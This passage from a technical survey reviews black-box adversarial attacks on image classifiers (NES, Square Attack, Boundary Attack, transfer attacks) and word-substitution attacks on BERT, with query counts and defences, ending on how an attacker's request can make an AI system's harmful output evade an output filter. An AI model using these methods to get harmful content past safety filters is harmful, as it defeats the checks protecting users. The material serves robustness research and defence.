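Here F is the score and eᵢ changes only coordinate i. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 coordinates, so one full pass takes 2 × 268,203 = 536,406 queries. That gives the gradient at only one point, and the attacker needs a new gradient after each step. ZOO uses fewer queries per step by updating only a small batch of coordinates at a time, but it still needs many queries on large images.

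Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, accept a much rougher gradient in exchange for a lower cost. They use natural evolution strategies (NES), which change all coordinates at once. The attacker draws n random directions, ε₁ to εₙ, each with one random number per coordinate, and sends the image moved a short distance σ along each of them. The estimate is

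gradient ≈ 1 / (σ × n) × Σ F(x + σ × εᵢ) × εᵢ

This sum gives more weight to directions with higher scores. Ilyas and colleagues draw the directions in opposite pairs, ε and −ε, so each pair contributes the difference between two scores. This makes the method equivalent to finite differences along random directions.

In the two-feature example, suppose the attacker starts at (0, 0) with σ = 0.1. Along (1, −1) and its opposite, the scores are 0.9168 and 0.9309. Along (0.5, 1.5) and its opposite, they are 0.9047 and 0.9399. The formula turns these four scores into a gradient estimate of (−0.079, −0.097), while the true gradient is (−0.140, −0.070). Both signs are correct, so the attacker learns that raising either feature lowers the score. But the estimate gives b a larger effect than a, when a's true effect is twice as large as b's.

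NES saves no queries with two features, because a full finite-difference pass also takes four. On the 299 by 299 photograph, 50 pairs of directions take 100 queries instead of 536,406. The cosine of the angle between the resulting estimate and the true gradient is only about √(50 / 268,203) = 0.014, so a small step along the estimate improves the score by only about 1.4% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. But the attacker can make over 5,000 such estimates with the queries needed for one exact pass, and only has to improve the score enough to cross the threshold.

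Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on targeted attacks. With a perturbation limit of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of ImageNet images, using an average of 24,780 queries, and on 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images, using an average of 4,910. They estimated that earlier finite-difference attacks need millions of queries per image on ImageNet.

### Searching in blocks

The number of queries in a finite-difference pass grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so the attacker can reduce it by moving many pixels together. Qiu and colleagues search for a change of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge it to the size of the photograph. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, start with even fewer units by dividing a 256-by-256 grid into square blocks 32 pixels wide. The table shows how many queries a full pass would need in each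 case.

| What the attacker varies | Coordinates | Queries for one finite-difference pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every colour value of a 299 × 299 photograph | 268,203 | 536,406 |
| A 32 × 32 colour change, enlarged | 3,072 | 6,144 |
| Blocks 32 pixels wide, one set per colour channel | 192 | 384 |

Moon and colleagues noticed that when a gradient attack runs to the end, most pixels finish at one of the two extremes of the allowed range. Their attack therefore makes each of these blocks either brighter or darker by the full limit, without estimating a gradient. It starts with every block darker and measures how much brightening each one would raise the fitness. It switches the blocks with the largest gains, then checks whether switching any of them back would help. If the image still gets its correct label, the attack splits every block into four and repeats the process. Most attacks succeed while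 the blocks are still large.

Measuring every block again after each switch would use too many queries, so Moon and colleagues keep the old gains in a sorted list and remeasure only the top block. If its new gain is still higher than the next one on the list, they switch that block. This shortcut is safe when gains only shrink, because an old gain then can't be too low. That isn't guaranteed for neural networks, and Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel classifier on which the first switch gains 0.57 and the next gains 1.43. The shortcut still worked well in their tests. With a limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, the attack fooled an ImageNet classifier on 98.5% of images, using an average of 722 queries.

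Having more pixels also helps the attacker in one way. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that many tiny changes can add up to a large effect on the score, and a larger picture has room for more of them. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 attacks, shrank ImageNet pictures and found that classifiers were harder to fool on the smaller versions. Searching in blocks keeps the advantage of a large picture, since the change still covers all of it, without treating each pixel separately. But some effective changes don't fit the blocks, which is why Moon and colleagues keep splitting the blocks.

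### Square Attack and plain random search

Random search, one of the oldest optimisation methods, makes a random change and keeps it only if the fitness improves. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) made it competitive by choosing the random changes carefully. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, which move each colour value up or down by the maximum allowed. Each later step picks a square at a random position and moves all its pixels to one extreme, in the same direction within each colour channel. On a 299 by 299 photograph, the first squares are 67 pixels wide, and they shrink on a fixed schedule to about 24 pixels after 200 queries.

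The squares suit convolutional image networks, whose first layer applies small filters to windows of a few pixels. A change affects a filter most when it fills the whole window. If the windows are 3 by 3 pixels, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete windows, while a 3 by 12 strip of the same area contains only 10 and a 2 by 18 strip contains none.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on ResNet-50 by removing them one at a time. The attack averaged 401 queries when it changed scattered pixels independently. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced the average to 153, and shifting each colour channel of a square in a single direction reduced it to 73. The rule for accepting a change was the same in all three cases, so the whole saving came from the attacker's choice of candidates.

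The next table compares attacks on Inception-v3, another common ImageNet classifier. All are untargeted, use the classifier's scores, change each pixel value by at most 0.05 and make at most 10,000 queries. The last row comes from a more recent test in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026).

| Attack | Use of the scores | Success | Mean queries when successful | Tested by |
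|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES | compares | 69.5% | 114 | Qiu and colleagues |
| NES | rebuilds gradient | 80.3% | 1,660 | Moon and colleagues |
| SimBA | compares | 84.8% | 1,567 | Krone and colleagues |
| Bandits | rebuilds gradient | 94.9% | 1,030 | Moon and colleagues |
| Block search | compares | 98.5% | 722 | Moon and colleagues |
| CMA-ES | compares | 98.9% | 346 | Qiu and colleagues |
| SignHunter | estimates signs of the gradient | 99.0% | 471 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
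| Square Attack | compares | 99.7% | 197 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Square Attack | compares | 99.6% | 221 | Krone and colleagues |

SimBA is a random search that adds or subtracts one fixed pattern at a time. Bandits improves on NES by reusing the gradient from earlier steps and assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar slopes. The groups used different test images, and not all used the same copy of the network, so small differences between rows mean little.

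The mean query counts leave out the images on which an attack failed, which favors attacks that succeed only on easy images. (1+1)-ES has the lowest mean in the table for this reason, and its mean rises to 3,127 if each failure counts as 10,000 queries. Attacks with high success rates are at a disadvantage because their means include the hard images. Moon and colleagues corrected for this by looking only at images on which NES had also succeeded. On those, their block search needed 376 queries, Bandits 603 and NES 1,660.

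Neither the tests in the table nor the comparisons by Zheng and colleagues and by Zarzecki and Arabas include PSO. The best available evidence is indirect and favours random search. On CIFAR-10, Krone and colleagues ran Square Attack with a limit of 0.031, which keeps the Euclidean distance below 1.75. It fooled the classifier on all 9,498 images with an average of 147 queries, whereas AdversarialPSO averaged 1,224 queries at a mean Euclidean distance of 1.41. The classifiers were different, and AdversarialPSO spends some of its queries on shrinking the change, which probably explains part of the eightfold gap but hardly all of it.

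The ImageNet results also favor Square Attack. A version that limits the Euclidean distance to 5 succeeded on 92.9% of images against Inception-v3, with an average of 1,100 queries. AdversarialPSO succeeded on 82.0%, with an average of 2,833 queries and a mean distance of 3.83. A swarm might match Square Attack if it moved well-chosen squares instead of single coordinates, but there is some evidence against this. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared their Square Attack with an attack that runs CMA-ES on a fixed grid of tiles. On Inception-v3, the CMA-ES attack needed 630 queries, while Square Attack needed 197. For now, an attacker with score access has no good reason to prefer PSO to Square Attack on images.

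Square Attack has remained hard to beat. Krone and colleagues' attack, RIBA, trains a small network during the attack to predict how well a change will score, so it can test changes against the prediction before using a query. RIBA needed an average of 107 queries on CIFAR-10, about a quarter fewer than Square Attack, but it needed more than Square Attack on ImageNet. Square Attack's stripes and squares suit convolutional networks, which rely on small sliding filters. It also works well against vision transformers, which don't rely on such filters, and averaged 204 queries against one of them.

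Searches that only compare candidates can outperform attacks that use the true gradient. This can happen when a defence causes gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless without making the classifier much harder to fool. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained to resist a different kind of attack. A gradient attack with 100 restarts reduced its accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. SignHunter, another gradient-free attack, left accuracy at 94.9%, so a classifier that resists one such attack may still be vulnerable to another.

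### When every candidate gets the same label

If the attacker sees only labels and the classifier flags every particle in a swarm, all the particles have the same fitness. None can improve on its own best position, and the swarm's best is whichever one the attacker sent first. Moving the others towards it is no better than guessing, and may be worse because the particles crowd into one place. Genetic algorithms have the same problem, since selection has to choose parents at random. NES also fails because both images in every pair get the same label, so the differences and the estimated gradient are zero.

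Flat fitness does little harm if random changes often succeed. In Qiu and colleagues' tests on VGG-16, an older image network, all three searches needed a median of three queries at a limit of 0.05. An attacker who saw only labels could have fooled the classifier on about half of those images by trying a few random changes. Targeted attacks are much harder. On ResNet-50, even with scores to guide them, CMA-ES succeeded on 77.1% of images and (1+1)-ES on 6.2%. With only labels, an attacker could send thousands of random candidates without seeing the label change.

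Attacks for this setting therefore start from an image that is already misclassified, as AdversarialPSO's reduction step does. The attacker can compute the distance to the original image without querying the classifier, so these attacks use that distance as the fitness measure.

The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, is the classic example. It starts from a heavily distorted image, for example one with so much random noise that the label has changed. In each round it takes a random step that keeps the distance to the original roughly constant, then a small step towards the original. If the result is still misclassified, the attack continues from there. Otherwise it tries another direction. It gradually moves along the decision boundary to an image that differs only slightly from the original.

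In the two-feature example, the attacker could start at (1, 1), which passes at a distance of 1.414 from the original. Five queries on the straight line from there to the original, each halving the remaining interval, bring the passing point to (0.844, 0.844), at a distance of 1.193. The attacker then tries one point on each side of the line, (0.95, 0.65) and (0.65, 0.95). Both are 1.151 from the original, but the classifier passes the first and flags the second, so the attacker learns which way to move. The closest point on the boundary, (1, 0.5), is in that direction, at a distance of 1.118.

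HopSkipJump, a refinement of the Boundary Attack, estimates a gradient from the labels. It first moves to the boundary by repeated halving, as in the example. Then it tries many small random steps, adding the direction of each step that leaves the image misclassified and subtracting the direction of each one that doesn't. This calculation is close to the NES formula, with +1 and −1 in place of the scores. The resulting sum points roughly straight across the boundary. The attack jumps in that direction, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original image, and repeats.

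This approach depends on any blend of two images being a valid image. The attacker can therefore move smoothly from a misclassified image to the original and stop anywhere on the way.

Ilyas and colleagues used a similar start to attack a classifier that returned only its ten highest scores. The label the attacker wants is usually missing from that list, so there is no score to raise. They therefore began with an image of the wanted class and gradually tightened the limit on how far it could differ from the original image, while keeping the label in the top ten. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of images but needed an average of 104,342 queries, four times as many as when the classifier returned all its scores. It also made Google's commercial image service label a picture of skiers "dog".

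Attacks with label access need far fewer queries than they once did, but they still tend to need more than attacks with scores. In 2019, Moon and colleagues wrote that attacks with label access typically needed up to a million queries per image. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), they now need thousands, while strong attacks with scores may need only dozens. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) gives 10,000 to 50,000 queries for targeted attacks. Untargeted attacks on small pictures can need far fewer. In a test that *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports, RayS needed an average of 207 queries on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes. RayS was the best random search with label access in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark.

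### Attacks through a surrogate

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an image that fools a surrogate model, then sends it to the target. This requires no gradient from the target, but the attacker normally has the surrogate's weights and uses its gradient.

A change can fit the surrogate so closely that it fails on other models. To prevent this, SIA, the best untargeted transfer attack in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, applies different transformations to different copies of the image and searches for a change that works on all of them. Other attacks use several surrogates at once. The benchmark's best combination of two methods, SIA with a group of surrogates, succeeded 78.5% of the time, averaged over the target models. That rate is high for an attack that makes no queries, but well below those of the best attacks with score access. It also applies only to untargeted attacks, and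 making a target return one chosen wrong label is much harder with transfer alone.

How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. Zheng and colleagues tested twelve networks from four families and found that attacks usually transferred well within a family but less predictably between families. Attacks developed on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, worked well on Swin, a transformer, even though the two process images differently. Transfer was very weak between ordinary networks and those trained on adversarial examples. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained may therefore pick a poor surrogate and, without querying the target, have no way to tell.

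The attacks with the lowest query counts now prepare a change on a surrogate and then check it against the target. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the best attack with score access (MCG) and the best with label access (CISA) both work this way. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* started an existing targeted attack that needs only labels from a change made on a surrogate. This reduced the average on ImageNet from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12. The gap between the average and the median suggests that the surrogate's change is nearly enough for many images, but that a minority still need a long search.

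*Latent Danger Zone* reports the lowest average, 2.19 queries per image for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-100, with a success rate of 97.8%. In the same test, a rival attack called CDMA succeeded 98.9% of the time with an average of 6.39 queries. With so few queries, nearly all the work has to happen before the attacker contacts the target. These figures apply to attackers who can prepare on models that resemble the target, so they aren't evidence that searches have become a hundred times better since Square Attack. The 2.19 is also the developers' own result on small images. Among the attacks tested above that don't need such models, RIBA has the lowest average on CIFAR-10, at 107 queries. On photographs, Square Attack's average ranges from 31 queries on VGG-16, in the test by Andriushchenko and colleagues, to 221 on Inception-v3. All these figures are for attackers who can see the classifier's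 scores and will accept any wrong label.

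## Searching over words instead of pixels

An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1% but can change text only in whole steps, since no word lies 1% of the way from "good" to "great". Image attacks that halve a successful change, or that stop partway between two blended pictures, therefore have no direct counterpart for sentences. At best, the attacker can restore the original words one at a time and check whether the classifier still gives the wrong label.

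Changing a single word can also change the true label. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that identifies gender from a sentence. Replacing "she" with "he" changes the classifier's answer, but the new answer is correct, so the attack has failed.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, list four things an attacker may have to preserve: the meaning, the grammar, most of the characters, and an unaltered look. They illustrate these with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar, and using "gonna" would make a reader suspicious. Which of the four matter depends on the attacker's purpose. A plagiarist needs correct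 grammar, but someone who only wants friends to understand a message may not. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the true label, but swapping "wherefore" and "why", which mean the same thing, could change the correct label for a classifier that separates Early Modern English from modern English.

Attackers can edit characters, words or whole sentences. Misspellings often fool a classifier, but readers notice them and a spelling corrector can undo them. Paraphrasing a whole sentence changes so much that the original label may no longer be correct. Much of the research therefore concerns word substitution, which means replacing some words with others of similar meaning.

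### How many sentences there are to try

Suppose a text has W words and the attacker has T substitutes for each. Every word then has T + 1 options, including staying as it is. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the number of changed texts as

(T + 1)^W − 1

where the 1 is the original text. For 20 words with 10 substitutes each, that is 11²⁰ − 1, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. An attacker who could send a million queries per second would need about 21 million years to try them all.

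The number of candidates shrinks quickly when the attacker limits how many words may change. Zang and colleagues discard any text in which more than 25% of the words differ. In a 20-word sentence that allows five swaps, which leaves 1.6 billion candidates. With one swap there are only 200, so an attacker could test them all. One swap is often enough: *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) found that most successful attacks on three kinds of classifier had changed a single word. A more sophisticated search is worthwhile only for texts where no single swap works.

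### A swarm of sentences

Zang and colleagues first choose the possible substitutes for each word, which fixes the search space, and then search it with a version of particle swarm optimization (PSO).

The substitutes come from HowNet, a dictionary that describes the senses of over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. One word can replace another if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. Only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs may change. On short film reviews, HowNet gives an average of 11 substitutes per word, compared with about three from WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms. WordNet has no synonym for "pie", while HowNet offers "cheese", "ham", "pizza" and dozens more. Replacing "pie" with "ham" doesn't change a reviewer's opinion of a film, so the swap is acceptable when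 attacking a sentiment classifier, but it would make a recipe wrong.

In the search itself, a particle's position is a whole sentence, with one coordinate per word. Its fitness is the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, so the attack needs score access. Velocity can no longer be a distance, because there is no distance to move along. It becomes a number for each word that sets the probability of a swap:

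new v = w × v + (1 − w) × [I(p, x) + I(g, x)]

probability of a swap = sigmoid(new v)

As in the continuous version, w is the inertia weight, p is the particle's own best position and g is the swarm's best. I is 1 if the two sentences have different words at that place and −1 if they have the same word. A word is therefore most likely to change if it differs from the word at that place in both best sentences.

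A toy example shows how the pieces fit together. A classifier labels the review "The film is a slow but moving story" as positive, and the attacker wants it labelled negative. The classifier adds up a weight for each word and applies the sigmoid function to get its confidence in "negative". Four words can change:

| Word (weight) | Substitutes (weights) |
|---|---|
| film (0) | movie (−0.1), picture (0.3) |
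| slow (0.5) | unhurried (0.2), leisurely (0.4) |
| moving (−1.5) | touching (−1.2), affecting (−0.6) |
| story (0) | tale (−0.2), narrative (0.5) |

The original sentence's scores add up to −1.0, which gives a confidence of 0.269. The label flips when the confidence rises above 0.5. The 25% limit allows at most two swaps in an eight-word sentence, which gives 32 changed sentences, and only two of them flip the label.

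Each particle starts as the original text with one random word swap, so the search begins close to the original. Suppose particle 1 replaces "moving" with "affecting" (0.475), particle 2 replaces "story" with "narrative" (0.378), and particle 3 replaces "film" with "movie" (0.250). Particle 1 is the swarm's best.

Each round has two moves. In the first, a particle moves towards its own best sentence with a probability that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run. Particle 2 is already at its own best, so this move changes nothing. In the second, the particle moves towards the swarm's best sentence with a probability that rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Particle 2 differs from particle 1, the swarm's best, in two words, "moving" and "narrative". Both words match particle 2's own best but not the swarm's, so the two I terms cancel. If particle 2's velocities start at zero, each of these words has a probability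 of 0.5 of changing to particle 1's word.

That gives four equally likely results. If both words change, particle 2 becomes a copy of particle 1, and if neither changes, it stays the same. If only "narrative" changes, particle 2 returns to the original review. If only "moving" changes, the sentence becomes "The film is a slow but affecting narrative", which has a confidence of 0.599 and is classified as negative. A person would still call it positive, so the attack is valid. The chance of this in the first round is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%.

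After these moves, the attack may mutate a particle by swapping one more word at random. The probability of a mutation is 1 − 2 × (share of words already changed), or zero if that is negative. For particle 1, with one of eight words changed, it is 0.75. Two of the eight possible swaps would flip the label, so if every swap is equally likely, the chance that particle 1 mutates and flips the label is about 19%. In this small example, random swaps help the attack more than the pull towards the best sentence does.

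Zang and colleagues print the formula with the signs of I reversed, probably by mistake. With those signs, the words most likely to change are those that already match the best sentences, where a change has no effect. TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements the attack, uses the signs given above. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (Huang and Chen, 2024), which adapts the swarm to Chinese, uses them too. The reversed signs would slow the swarm but not stop it. At the end of a run, when w is 0.2, a word with zero velocity that differs from both best sentences would change with a probability of 0.17 instead of 0.83.

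### What the swarm achieved against BERT

Zang and colleagues tested the attack on BERT, a language model that developers adapt to tasks such as classification, and on a BiLSTM, an older type of network. The attack used 60 particles and ran for at most 20 rounds. The texts were IMDB film reviews, single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), and sentence pairs that the classifier must label as consistent, contradictory or neither (SNLI).

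The attack fooled BERT on 98.7% of the IMDB reviews, 91.2% of the SST-2 sentences and 78.9% of the SNLI pairs. It changed 3.7% of the words in the IMDB reviews and 8.2% in the SST-2 sentences, or between one and two words per average SST-2 sentence. The IMDB results apply only to shorter reviews, because Zang and colleagues attacked texts of 10 to 100 words and the average IMDB review has 234.

As a validity check on SST-2, paid annotators labeled 200 of the changed sentences as positive or negative. They chose the original label 72.0% of the time for sentences that had fooled BERT and 90.0% of the time for unaltered sentences, so some of the disagreement is not due to the attack. But an annotator who has to guess will match the original label about half the time, so even sentences with no clear sentiment left would score around 50%.

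If 91.2% of attacks succeed and 72.0% of the results keep their label, about 66% of attempts are valid evasions. With a looser search space, an even larger share of successes can be invalid. Zang and colleagues also tested a genetic algorithm that took its substitutes from a word embedding, which places words with similar uses close together. When they relaxed its limits on similarity, its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but validity fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two rates shows that valid evasions fell slightly, from about 49% of attempts to 47%.

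The attack also works less well through a surrogate. When Zang and colleagues gave BERT the SST-2 sentences that had fooled the BiLSTM, it still labelled 64.7% of them correctly. BERT might have mislabelled some of the other 35% or so even without the attack, since it gets nearly 10% of ordinary sentences wrong.

It is hard to tell from these tests how much of the success comes from the swarm search (PSO) and how much from HowNet. Zang and colleagues combined three sets of substitutes with three search methods, but two of their nine rows, embedding substitutes with PSO and HowNet substitutes with a genetic algorithm, have identical figures throughout, so at least one is probably a mistake. The other rows are mixed on whether the search method or the substitutes helped more. Against BERT on SST-2, replacing a greedy search with PSO added 16 points with either WordNet or HowNet substitutes,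 while replacing WordNet with HowNet added 10. Against the BiLSTM on the same sentences, PSO added six points and HowNet added more than 14.

### The substitutes and the search

Yoo and colleagues tried to separate the two more carefully by running several search methods on identical search spaces, against BERT and an LSTM, and counting queries. Their simplest methods are greedy. A plain greedy search tests every substitute for every word, keeps the best swap and repeats this with the remaining words. In the toy example, it would pick "affecting" after eight queries and find "narrative" after six more.

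Greedy search takes fewer queries if the attacker ranks the words first. The attacker hides or deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's confidence depends on it, then goes through the words from most to least important, trying substitutes for one word at a time. In a 20-word text with 10 substitutes per word, making three swaps this way takes 20 queries for the ranking and 30 for the substitutes, for a total of 50. Without ranking, it takes 200 + 190 + 180 = 570. For a 200-word text, the totals are 230 with ranking and 5,970 without.

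Beam search works like plain greedy search but keeps several of the best sentences after each round, so it can recover when the best first swap doesn't lead to a successful attack. Particle swarm optimization (PSO) uses the most queries. In Yoo and colleagues' version, each mutation tests the available substitutes for every word before choosing one. With 200 possible swaps and 60 particles, that can take 12,000 queries per round, and the search may run for 20 rounds.

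The table shows results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. Each column corresponds to a different source of substitutes.

| Search method | Embedding (GloVe) | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word ranking | 33.2% (187) | 55.3% (232) | 92.3% (344) |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam search, 8 kept | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
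| PSO | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

With HowNet substitutes, PSO used 181 times as many queries as the ranked greedy search, and its success rate was 4.3 percentage points higher. Compared with beam search, PSO's success rate was only 1.2% higher on average across all the tests, and it used 6.3 times as many queries. Including one extreme case left out of that average raises the query ratio to 10.8.

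The source of substitutes mattered much more than the search method. Switching from the embedding to HowNet raised the ranked greedy search's success rate from 33.2% to 92.3%, while switching from that search to PSO added at most 20 points in any column. The search that took the least work succeeded almost twice as often with HowNet substitutes as PSO did with embedding substitutes. Even a greedy search in random word order reached 72.3% with HowNet.

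The one clear exception is short film reviews with HowNet substitutes, where the ranked greedy search fooled BERT only 53.6% of the time, against 82.4% for PSO. A ranking can easily mislead when a text has few words to change. But the plain greedy search reached 78.6% with an average of 214 queries, about a tenth as many as PSO, so most of the gap comes from the ranking. Yoo and colleagues recommend word ranking for long texts or tight budgets, and beam search or PSO otherwise. An attacker who pays for queries would rarely have a reason to choose PSO.

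Some of the additional successes with HowNet are probably sentences that no longer mean the same thing, so its high success rate doesn't show that its substitutes are better. The searches in the embedding column strictly limit how far a new word's embedding may lie from the old one's, while those in the HowNet column have no such limit. Yoo and colleagues kept each search space the same for all methods but didn't ask people whether the changed texts still had their original labels.

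### Stricter checks on meaning

Morris and colleagues examined how often that happens with two attacks meant to preserve meaning, TextFooler (a greedy search with word ranking) and an earlier genetic algorithm. They asked people whether each change had preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70, both below the study's minimum of 4. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT classified the new version as negative, which was a reasonable label for the altered text.

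In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. People asked to tell altered film reviews from real ones were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its checks. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. People now agreed on average that the meaning was the same, with scores of about 4 on each set of reviews. The last column below shows the results with only the stricter word check dropped. MNLI is a second collection of sentence pairs.

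| Texts | TextFooler | Stricter checks | Stricter checks without the word check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the limit on individual words. The grammar check had little effect. Without it, success on the film-review sentences would have been 11.6% instead of 10.6%.

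Changing the search method again mattered far less than changing the checks. Under the strict checks, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of the film-review sentences and the greedy search on 10.6%. Under TextFooler's original checks, the rates were 95.0% and 91.1%. The genetic algorithm gained at most four points and used more than 40 times as many queries. When an attack paper introduces a new search and a new set of substitutes together, successes that come from looser rules can therefore be wrongly credited to the search.

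BERT is less safe than the 5% to 15% in the strict column might suggest. Automatic similarity scores are crude, and a threshold high enough to remove most bad swaps will also remove many good ones. Morris and colleagues also require more than an evasion attack needs. Replacing "pie" with "ham" would probably fail their test even where the true label stays the same. For short film reviews, the real rate of valid evasion by word swaps probably lies between their 10.6% and the roughly 66% implied by Zang and colleagues' figures. This range is rough because the two numbers come from different attacks and somewhat different collections of sentences. Morris and colleagues tested only swaps of single words, and did not test how BERT would cope with careful paraphrases.

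Some odd attacks succeed even under strict checks. BERT correctly labelled the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", but changing "film" to "films" flipped the label, even though no reader would judge the review differently.

### Training on the changed sentences

A natural defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds attack examples with their original labels to the training data and retrains the classifier. Zang and colleagues tried it on the BiLSTM with 692 examples, a tenth the size of the SST-2 training set. Their attack had succeeded 93.8% of the time, and retraining lowered that by only 2.93 percentage points.

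Some of those examples were probably mislabelled, because the swaps had changed what the sentence said about the film. Zang and colleagues therefore repeated the training with 692 examples they had hand-picked as valid. This time the success rate fell by 4.33 points, a better result, but the attack still succeeded nine times in ten.

Training on more adversarial examples doesn't obviously make a classifier harder to fool. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to a training set of 9,595 film-review sentences, and in another test they added 825 examples that had passed their stricter checks. Neither addition made BERT significantly more robust. They note that the original TextFooler paper had reported an improvement, so the evidence is mixed.

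Researchers have since tried to limit a classifier's sensitivity to word swaps more directly. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) reports that an ordinary BERT classifier got 92.1% of IMDB reviews right, but only 10.3% when TextFooler could change them. The paper's training method, based on what it calls a growth bound matrix, did better than the earlier defences it was compared with. *S-GBT* (2026) aims for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no allowed combination of swaps can change the label. Such a guarantee would hold against both swarm and greedy searches, because no allowed swaps would succeed. But it covers only the substitutes on the defender's list, and an attacker can use words that aren't on it.

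### Do newer language models resist better?

Adapted versions of BERT remain easy to fool. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) tested BERT classifiers that detect biased text and found that the TextFooler attack succeeded 55% to 67% of the time. Against the classifier that TextFooler fooled 67% of the time, a second attack, A2T, succeeded only 25% of the time. One attack's success rate therefore doesn't measure a classifier's robustness in general.

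Better training seems to raise the number of swaps an attacker needs. In the BeamAttack tests, attacks that changed one to three words worked most often on the BiLSTM, less often on BERT and least often on RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind as BERT. Successful attacks with four or more changes were most common on RoBERTa and least common on the BiLSTM. Attackers could still fool the stronger models, but more of their successes needed heavy editing, which creates more chances to damage the meaning.

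There is much less evidence for large language models that act as classifiers. Some recent work, such as *Evasion Attacks* (2026), tests text classifiers with a fixed set of surface edits instead of running a search, although the paper stresses that a proper evaluation has to check meaning and fluency as well as the label. Huang and Chen tested two large language models, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but couldn't run their swarm on them directly because a chatbot that answers "positive" or "negative" doesn't reliably supply a confidence score. They used changed sentences from a local model instead.

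On Chinese customer reviews, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 57.7% for ERNIE Bot and from 84.7% to 66.5% for Tongyi Qianwen. BERT, which the swarm attacked directly, fell from 93.4% to 32.8%. The large models may have lost less accuracy because they understand altered text better, or only because the attack on them was weaker. In Zang and colleagues' tests, BERT too was much harder to fool with sentences made for another model. To test these explanations, researchers would have to run the same search with the same substitutes directly against both kinds of classifier, and have people check the labels of the altered reviews.

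## What changes when the target is an output filter

An attacker can try to fool a sentiment classifier by rewriting a review and submitting it. With an output filter, the attacker can't edit the text directly, because the AI system writes the text that the filter checks. The attacker controls only the request, which has to make the system produce the content the attacker wants in a form the filter doesn't flag.

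### The attacker's problem

Call the request u, the model that answers it the generator G, and the random choices it makes while picking words r. The output is

y = G(u, r)

The filter computes a harm score f(y) and blocks the output if the score reaches a threshold t. Let h(y) be 1 if the output is harmful and also usable for the attacker's purpose, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants a request with a high chance of success, which is

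P(u) = probability over r that f(G(u, r)) < t and h(G(u, r)) = 1

In an image attack, the attacker chooses the picture that the classifier scores. A given picture normally gets the same score every time, and the attacker can measure its distance from the original without querying the classifier.

The filter problem has no original input that the attacker must stay close to. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers limit changes to images because replacing a cat with a dog isn't an interesting attack. A harmful output is a failure whatever the request looked like, so the attacker may send any request. This makes the search space much larger than in an image attack, but h is far harder to check than a distance.

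### Between the request and the score

In the four-pixel example, darkening one pixel lowered the score by a predictable amount, but changing one word in a request has a much less predictable effect. The reply may stay the same or change completely. A particle swarm relies on better points lying near good ones, so it becomes much less effective if similar requests lead to very different outputs.

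Control is less indirect when the filter also receives the request, because the attacker then writes part of what the filter judges.

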